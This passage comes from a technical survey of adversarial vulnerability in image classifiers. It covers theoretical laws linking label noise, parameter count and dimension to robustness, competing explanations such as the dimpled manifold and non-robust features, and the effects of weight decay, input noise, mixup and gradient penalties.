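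A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so this vulnerability has no particular location. The model fits the noise using many directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary, but an attacker can move an input along them. Hao and Zhang trace the problem to the noise, because the fitted weights stay bounded without it. They prove similar results for very wide two-layer networks.

### The law of adversarial risk

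In the worked example, wrong labels were dense enough that an attacker could reach one from most inputs. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a general version of this result for every interpolating classifier, whatever its design or training method. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that some change of size up to ρ can push into the wrong class, which is 1 minus robust accuracy.

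The theorem applies to a two-class problem in which each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Choose a bounded region of inputs, let μ be the probability that an input falls in it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the number of training points m satisfies

m ≥ (8N / (μη)) × ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ/4.

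The proof first discards balls that contain too little probability. The remaining balls still cover much of the region, and with enough training data, each is likely to contain a mislabelled point. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so a change of size at most ρ can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled point. The classifier has fitted the wrong label there, so the attack succeeds. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues used the same idea but assumed the data lay in dense balls, each containing only one true class.

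The bound is conservative in the worked example. With ρ = 0.02, covering the line takes 50 balls. At η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 61,000 training points to guarantee an adversarial risk of 25%, whereas 1,000 points already gave a risk of about 87%.

In high dimensions, the required amount of data is impractically large. Covering the whole space of 784-pixel MNIST images at an l-infinity distance of 0.2 takes at least 10^500 balls. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, but Paleka and Sanyal calculate that this alone cannot explain the measured effect of label noise on CIFAR-10, because the images would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

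No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where the number of training points can grow exponentially with the dimension d (as 1.01^d). A classifier can fit every label, right and wrong, and still have an adversarial risk close to zero. The training points are so far apart that, for almost all inputs, an adversarial perturbation cannot reach the tiny regions around the mislabelled ones.

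Training evidently does not produce such classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the networks' inductive bias is the reason, meaning the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In their example, the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and a classifier gives each wrong label a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem on the line and a wide bar just above it. The stem causes hardly any errors on real inputs, but a small upward move puts any input under the bar in the wrong class. The example shows how this could happen, but it doesn't establish that networks behave this way.

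### Wrong labels in experiments

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on a simple task. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network, and attacked it with PGD, allowing changes of up to about 0.25 per pixel.

With little pixel noise, the network could not distinguish the copies of an image, so it could not fit the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise it could fit them, and adversarial error rose faster than test error. At the highest noise level, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped. On the full MNIST collection, adversarial error also rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels grew.

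They also found that most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. The timing also fits the theory. After 20 iterations, the network had learned the correctly labelled points but not the mislabelled ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted every label, and there were many more. Stopping training early is therefore one way to avoid these spikes. Adversarial training also leaves some wrong labels unfitted.

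Random label flips may have a larger effect than real labelling mistakes, though. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) that three people had relabelled by majority vote. About 9% of the new labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. They trained networks to fit these labels completely, then compared them with networks trained on clean labels and networks trained on labels with the same rate of random errors.

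On both collections, random errors made the networks more vulnerable than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels. This is probably because people mislabel unusual images, and a spike around an unusual image has few ordinary inputs near it. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had high memorisation scores, which means that a network rarely gets them right unless they are in its training data.

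An attacker gains little by choosing which labels to corrupt instead of corrupting them at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random errors cause at least half as much adversarial risk as the worst choice of errors, if the random case is allowed twice as large a change to the input and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor.

The CIFAR-10 comparison also suggests that wrong labels can explain only part of a network's vulnerability to attack. Networks trained on the standard labels are already easy to attack, and training on labels with a further 9% of human errors made little difference. Sanyal and colleagues likewise conclude that removing label noise would not be enough to make a network robust.

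### The universal law of robustness

The sphere example leaves open what kind of model could fit wrong labels without steep slopes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give part of the answer: such a model needs far more parameters than it takes merely to fit the data. If a function f with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions to below the noise level, its l2 Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

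√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound also grows in proportion to how far the training error is below the noise level, so a function that fits more of the noise has to be steeper. The law is again stated for regression, with labels between −1 and 1 and squared error, though a version covers other losses. It rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, so that no function of the input could predict them perfectly.
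- The parameters are of limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs follow an isoperimetric distribution, or a mixture of several. This means that a function of limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

Isoperimetry requires that, for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by at least t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this when the typical length of an input is about 1.

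The proof considers one fixed function at a time. Suppose each label is randomly −1 or 1. At least one of these values is far from the function's average output. By isoperimetry, the function comes near that value with probability only about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. Around half the training points have that label, so the chance of fitting all of them is about exp(−nd/L²).

Training can select from many functions, which makes a fit more likely. Every function that p parameters can express is close to one of roughly e^p functions, again up to logarithmic factors. The chance that any of these fits the data is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

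For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10 to fit noisy labels, and a model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would need about 154 million parameters. These figures are rough because natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar estimate for MNIST, which they call highly speculative. Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they estimate 1 to 10 million parameters, while published robust models had about 0.2 to 3 million.

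The law is close to the best possible. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually at least a fixed distance apart, so a model can place a wide, gentle bump on each training point without the bumps overlapping. Such a model needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the points and their labels, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the data grow. A large enough model can therefore fit wrong labels in high dimensions without steep slopes. But the law doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, and the linear models of Hao and Zhang become steep despite having plenty of parameters.

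The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with unlimited weights that breaks the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it without any such limit. With m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. If its slope is at most L, the slope can change by at most 2L at a crease, so limiting the slope also limits every weight that affects the output.

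### The steepest point and the typical input

The Lipschitz constant depends only on the function's steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A model can therefore satisfy their law and still have high robust accuracy if its spikes are few, extremely narrow and far from almost every real input. A classifier's Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of its logits, which doesn't affect the decision boundaries.

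von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number, which plays the part of the parameter count. Suppose p is at least n, and a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error that any classifier in the set can achieve. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, its average distance to the boundary is then at most of order √(p/(nd)), or of order 1/√d if that is larger.

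When p is close to n, the bound is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10 before constants. As in the original law, a network needs about nd parameters to keep the average distance from shrinking as the dimension grows. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy. This version is much more informative about typical inputs, although many inputs can still be very close to the boundary even when the average distance is large.

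### Other distributions and robust generalisation

Real data may not be isoperimetric. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the √(nd/p) bound to inputs that concentrate less tightly, under an extra condition on how rich the set of functions is. Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded space. Their first bound is √(n/p), which is weaker by a factor of √d.

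Their second bound, of order n^(1/d), applies to any function that fits the data below the noise level, however many parameters it has. The bound grows with n because neighbours among n points in d dimensions are about n^(−1/d) apart, and two close neighbours with different noisy labels force a steep slope. In one dimension the bound is proportional to n, which matches the worked example. For CIFAR-10, however, 50,000^(1/3072) is about 1.004, so the bound is uninformative unless the images have a very low effective dimension.

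None of these bounds involves robust accuracy on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left that connection as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for regression with squared error. Let T be the ordinary training error, σ² the noise level, and ρ the size of the attack. An attack can move the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lρ, so the error on attacked training points is at most (√T + Lρ)². The error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack. The gap between the two is therefore at least

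σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

With σ² = 1, T = 0.5, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.65 on attacked training data but at least 1 on attacked new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise can therefore look considerably more robust on its training data than it is.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For all functions of limited slope taken together, the bound is still of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues found without attacks. When only functions with small error are considered, the kind training is likely to produce, the bound also depends on the size of the attack.

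## Spikes from many input dimensions and gaps in the data

Networks trained on correct labels have spikes too. One reason is that an image has thousands of features, so changes that are invisible in any single feature can add up to a large change in the logit.

### How small changes add up

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 features, changing each feature by 0.01 was enough to reverse the prediction. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel value. At that limit, an attacker can move the logit by 4.8 even if the weights are half as large, at 0.05 or −0.05. That is enough to raise a probability from 0.08 to 0.92. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the logit by only 0.09.

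Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features, weights of average size m and changes of at most ε per feature, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n. A random shift grows only with √n, so the worst case is about 55 times as large as a typical random shift for CIFAR-10 and about 390 times as large for ImageNet.

Researchers had previously blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, because designers choose units such as ReLU that are easy to train and behave almost linearly. As evidence, they introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is the worst possible change of that size. A logistic regression that separates MNIST 3s from 7s had an error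 rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST digits altered by the same amount, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. Adding random noise of the same size during training only lowered the network's error rate under attack to 86.2%.

The attack's success shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, but not that the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their attacked versions lie on different linear pieces of the surface, and that the surface bends more often in the attack direction than in random ones. The very short linear ranges that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured are also evidence against taking the linear explanation literally. Small changes can still add up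 on a bent surface if the logit keeps moving in the same direction, but multiplying slope by distance gives a poor estimate of the total change.

The rule also assumes that weights stay the same size as features are added. They may not, so extra dimensions can produce spikes but don't always do so. For example, if someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with four copies, a classifier could divide each weight by four, and the worst-case shift would stay the same.

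In practice, networks do seem to become easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. One of them sorted photographs of vegetable seeds, using a small classifier combined with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. At the lowest resolution, fooling it on 90% of the images required changing each pixel value by up to about a third of a gray level. At the highest, a tenth was enough. But the l2 length of the whole change roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, because there were 39 times as many values to change, so whether the attack became easier depends on the norm.

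### Slopes that multiply through the layers

In a deep network, a change to the input passes through every layer, and each layer multiplies the size of the change by at most a factor called the layer's norm. ReLU units never enlarge a change, so the product of the layers' norms is the upper limit on the slope described earlier. The actual slope can be far below this limit. With twenty layers, the limit is 6.7 if each layer's norm is 1.1 and about 3,300 if it is 1.5.

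Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger norms reduce the cross-entropy loss further, just as an ever steeper curve did for the perfectly separated borrowers. In a ReLU network without biases, making the weights 10% larger in each of 20 layers multiplies every logit by 6.7. This raises a two-class example's margin from 2 to 13.5 and reduces its loss from 0.13 to about 0.000001. Some networks prevent this growth by keeping each layer's norm at 1.

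Scaling up the logits makes the probabilities jump more sharply, but it doesn't move the decision boundary, for the same reason that changing the temperature doesn't. So scaling can't explain why labels flip so close to ordinary images. Training must also have put the boundary too close to those images.

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity show in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models* that even linear models can end up with a badly placed boundary. If a point's n coordinates are all 1, a flat boundary through the origin can be at most √n away from it, or about 55 for n = 3,072. A boundary with random weights of 1 and −1 is only about 0.8 away on average, however large n is. Training starts from random weights, so it has to find a very unusual direction for the weights to move the boundary far from the data.

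Training judged by accuracy alone can also stop too early. When Megyeri and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, accuracy levelled off long before the distance to the boundary did. Without regularisation, that distance peaked and then fell as the weights grew. They attribute the fall to large weights turning the logistic curve almost into a step, so that the loss depends mainly on the few misclassified examples, which pull the boundary out of position.

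### Errors too rare to find by sampling

A model can be wrong in regions that contain no training or test data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using a task with no wrong or ambiguous labels. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to identify which sphere the point is on.

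A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, classified 20 million new points without error. A search using PGD then looked for errors, returning the point to its own sphere after each step so that its true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

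A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. After a suitable rotation of the input, it assigns a point to the inner sphere when

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² < 1.

It classifies every point correctly if each coefficient α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than 1 in 100 billion. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker shifts the point toward the axes with high coefficients until the sum exceeds 1.

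With an unlimited supply of new training points, this network learned a perfect boundary. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a boundary with no errors and trained it further on cross-entropy, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 steps there were adversarial examples again. Training to lower the loss had moved the boundary, which scaling alone would not have done.

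Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this is about 0.10 when 1% of points are misclassified and 0.23 when one in ten million is. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. The errors are hardest to reach when they form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost that far. The networks they trained, of three different designs, came close to this limit.

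The limit doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The simple network made none when trained on enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

Real images are also spread much less evenly than points on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, so geometry does not require errors to be this close.

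Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a similar theorem, which assumes that each class of images is spread fairly evenly over the space. They drew a box around each class and estimated its volume as e^(−λn). For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so each class occupies a tiny fraction of the space and the theorem guarantees nothing. The original collections were too small, so the estimates rely on many altered copies of each photograph, but the departure from the assumption is enormous. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), too, the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

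### The dimpled manifold

If real images occupy so little of the space, most directions lead away from them, into regions where training barely constrains the classifier. Suppose one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. Gradient descent changes the weight on a feature in proportion to the feature's value, so the weights on this pixel keep their random starting values. The response surface can slope steeply in that direction by chance, and minimising the loss does not flatten it.

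Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training makes use of such directions. Natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold is like a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, with cats and dogs scattered across it. In their account, the decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet instead of standing upright between the cats and dogs. In a fast first phase of training, the boundary moves close to the sheet and stays there. In a slower second phase, it develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs.

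Steep slopes perpendicular to the sheet make this easier. If the logit for "cat" changes by 200 per unit of height, the boundary has to pass only 0.01 below a cat to give it a logit of 2, but an attacker then has to move the image only 0.01 to cross the boundary. If the logit changes by 2 per unit, the dimple has to be 1 unit deep, and the boundary has to bend sharply between neighbouring cats and dogs. On this account, most attacks look like noise because the change is nearly perpendicular to the sheet, so it does not make a cat look any more like a dog.

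Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the account, although the distance was already small before training. They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split attacks into a part perpendicular to the manifold and a part along it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the logits but made visually meaningful changes, such as turning the grass around a plane blue to suggest a ship at sea.

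Other evidence suggests that adversarial examples need not leave the manifold. In the sphere experiment, every error lay on the data surface. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for attacks that stay approximately on the manifold than for those that leave it, but Shamir and colleagues needed much larger changes to succeed on the manifold. Both results depend on how well a model approximates the manifold, which nobody can observe directly, and this may explain the disagreement. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) credits Haldar and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues with proofs that link vulnerability to the gap between the data's dimension and the input's.

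Recent measurements support the idea that the boundary runs close to images in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change that altered the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the shortest change perpendicular to that one, and so on for up to 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. When they tried random mixtures of these directions, the distance to the boundary usually stayed similar and grew smoothly as they added more directions. The boundary looks more like a broad sheet near the image than a few isolated pockets, though they did not test whether the sheet follows the image manifold.

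In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explored the set of inputs to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed that threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still looked like noise to a person and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. By the same measure, real images of a class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions tended to be lower when robust accuracy was higher, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

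Salvatore and colleagues conclude that these regions fill so much of the space that every image is close to all of them. The dimension count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search starts from noise that already varies in every dimension. If the search has to move only a short way, the results will vary in nearly every dimension too. The experiment is stronger evidence that a short move from almost any noise image makes an ordinary network confident of almost any class.

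### Faint patterns that predict the label

Steep directions may also be useful for classification, rather than just by-products of training. Suppose the pixel values of cat photographs average 0.01 above mid-gray and those of dog photographs 0.01 below, with independent random variation of 0.1 in each value. A single value is then very weak evidence, but the average of all 3,072 values varies by only 0.0018, so it identifies the animal almost perfectly. An attacker who darkens a cat photograph by 0.02, or about five gray levels, gives it the average brightness of a dog photograph. The resulting jump in the classifier's output is a spike, because the photograph still shows a cat.

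*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. The paper considers two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, with its outputs rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. Ordinary training rewards useful features, whether or not they are robust.

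To test whether real image collections contain such features, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and used it to attack its own training images. Each attack changed an image almost invisibly, by an l2 distance of at most 0.5, to make the network output a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. A slightly altered dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

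| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class relabelled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. When the wrong class is chosen at random, the visible content may still help a little, because an attack can slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. In the last row, every class becomes the next one on the list, so a network that relied only on visible content would get almost every test image wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, so it had learned something from the attack's faint changes that also holds for real photographs.

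Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They built new training images to match the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 85.4%, and its robust accuracy was 48.2% for l2 changes of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% clean accuracy and 4.5% robust accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found that the gain in robustness nearly vanishes under stronger attacks. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

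Some of these features may be easier for people to recognise than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Where the accounts disagree

Accumulation over many pixels is compatible with all the other explanations. It describes how a faint change in the input becomes a large change in the output, but not why the network has weights that respond to the faint change. The dimpled manifold and non-robust features explanations seem to offer competing answers to that question.

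Shamir and colleagues interpret the mislabelled images differently. The attack moves each cat from just above the boundary to just below it, and each dog the other way. A new network trained on the shifted images with their new labels has to put its boundary between them, roughly where the first network had it, so it classifies real cats and dogs correctly. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, with directions off the manifold corresponding to non-robust features.

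The accounts still differ on what an attack exploits. Flattening the surface along a direction that carries no information about real images discards nothing useful, although Shamir and colleagues expect it to make training harder. But if a faint pattern predicts the label, a network that ignores it loses evidence. Non-robust features also directly explain why an attack designed for one network often fools others, because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Shamir and colleagues leave this transfer between networks as an open problem.

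Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features need not be the only cause. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and are useless as training data. Crawford and colleagues examined how common such examples are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. If an attack also changed the copies' output substantially, they took it to exploit a feature of the data. If their output barely changed, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to the attacked network.

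When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked CIFAR-10 images, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples designed not to fool the copies returned to the correct label. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, while larger attacks mostly exploited features of the data. In classifying attacks this way, Crawford and colleagues assume that all the copies learn the same features, and they expect many attacks to involve both bugs and features.

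## Penalties on weights, slopes and curvature

Plain cross-entropy has no term that penalises steep slopes in the response surface, so an obvious way to get a smoother classifier is to add one. Weight decay, the oldest penalty and the one that needs the least computation, limits the slope only indirectly. Later methods penalise the slope or curvature directly at the training points, which takes more computation at every step.

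### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds the squared weights to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the l2 length of the list of weights. The penalty's effect is easiest to see on the perfectly separated borrowers, where training without it keeps steepening the curve for as long as it runs. Suppose that, after rescaling, every defaulter is at x = 1, everyone else is at x = −1, and the midpoint is at 0. Each borrower contributes ln(1 + e^(−w)) to the cross-entropy, which falls as w grows, while the penalty rises. The total is lowest where αw = 1/(1 + e^w). At α = 0.01, this gives w = 3.4 and a steepest slope of 0.84. Making α a hundred times smaller raises w only to 7.2.

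The penalty also caps ‖w‖ for any training data. With all weights at zero, a two-class logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The minimum of the penalised loss can't be higher than this, so at the minimum (α/2)‖w‖² is at most 0.693 and ‖w‖ is at most 1.18/√α. Since ‖w‖ is the l2 Lipschitz constant of the logit and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, the probability at α = 0.01 can never change faster than 2.9 per unit of distance, however many features there are.

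In a deep network, the product of the layers' norms also caps the slope, but this cap is far too loose to be useful. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2018) states it using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the squared weights of a 20-layer network add up to 200, the cap can be as high as 10^10, which happens when each layer's squared weights add up to 10.

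Weight decay also depends on how the weights are scaled. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, notes that if the inputs are rescaled, changing the first layer's weights can compensate and keep the function the same, but this changes the penalty. Bishop recommends a separate penalty strength for each group of weights.

Bishop also works out which weights shrink most by approximating the loss near its minimum as a quadratic. Along a direction where the loss has curvature h, weight decay multiplies the best-fitting weight by h/(h + α). The weight keeps 99% of its value if h is 100 times α, and 1% if h is a hundredth of α. Weight decay therefore mainly shrinks weights in directions that the data barely constrain. In the extreme case of the corner pixel that is black in every training image, h is zero, so its weight shrinks to zero and the surface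 becomes flat in that direction.

Early stopping has a similar effect. After τ steps from zero at learning rate η, gradient descent has reached a share 1 − (1 − ηh)^τ of the best-fitting weight, so 1/(ητ) acts roughly like α. In the borrower example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 take w to about 4.6, compared with 3.4 for weight decay at the matching α of 0.01. But networks start from random weights, so stopping early leaves the corner pixel's weight at its starting value, whereas weight decay would have shrunk it towards zero.

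Weight decay does make networks less steep in practice. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Weight decay cut the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images from 115 to 29 and raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 77.8%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% but increased the norm to 184. In plots of the decision boundaries around MNIST digits, weight decay made the boundaries less ragged without necessarily moving them further from the digits.

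### Noise added to training inputs

Another method is to add fresh random noise to each training input every time the model uses it, while keeping the label. This takes no extra passes through the network. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small noise amounts to penalising the slope.

The derivation is simplest for a model with a single output y(x), a target t and squared error. Let the noise ξ have a mean of zero and a variance of ν in each feature, with no correlation between features. For small noise,

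y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·∇y + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero, which leaves

(y − t)² + ν‖∇y‖² + ν(y − t) × (the sum of H's diagonal entries).

When small noise of variance ν is added to the inputs, the expected error is approximately the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared slope and a curvature term that can be negative. Bishop shows that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. The best y(x) there differs from the average target at x only by an amount proportional to ν, so y − t, averaged over the targets, is of order ν. The curvature term multiplies this difference by ν, which makes it of order ν². This result requires plenty of data and a model flexible enough to match the average target.

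For cross-entropy with two classes, the penalty is (ν/2) × ‖∇p‖² / (p(1 − p)). The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit z, so this equals

(ν/2) × p(1 − p) × ‖∇z‖².

The penalty therefore nearly vanishes wherever the model is confident. In the one-feature classifier with w = 200, p(1 − p) is about 2 × 10^−9 at a distance of 0.1 from the midpoint, so adding very small noise there barely penalises the step. Noise large enough to cross the step would raise the loss, but the derivation does not apply to noise that large. In image networks, the derivation may fail even at small noise levels, since Szymkowiak and colleagues found that linear predictions failed within a third of a gray level.

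High dimensions weaken the effect further. Noise of total length r has a variance of r²/n in each of n features, which gives a slope penalty of r²‖∇y‖²/n. A change of the same length along the gradient would move the output by r‖∇y‖, and the square of that is n times the penalty. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, which helps explain why Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise did little to protect against attacks.

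Noise can also lower accuracy on clean images. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the classes becoming less distinct in the network's internal representation. They prove that training for stable features under Gaussian noise reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. To protect accuracy, they add one term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster away from the boundaries and another that moves the cluster of noisy images toward the clean one.

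### Mixup and label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the labels that the model trains on by replacing a target probability of 1 with something lower. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit is ln(91), or about 4.5, above each of the others, whereas with plain cross-entropy the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This limits the height of the surface at the training points but not how suddenly it falls nearby.

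Mixup trains on blends of two examples. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, which encourages the probability to change steadily along the line between the two originals. Such lines cover very few of the directions around an image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) used both methods in its standard ImageNet training recipe, and the ordinarily trained network still had a robust accuracy of zero, even for changes of 1/255 per pixel value.

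### Penalties on the input gradient

Training can also penalise the slope without using noise. Drucker and LeCun proposed this in 1992 as double backpropagation. In the cross-entropy version that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used,

loss = CE + α × ‖∇ₓCE‖²,

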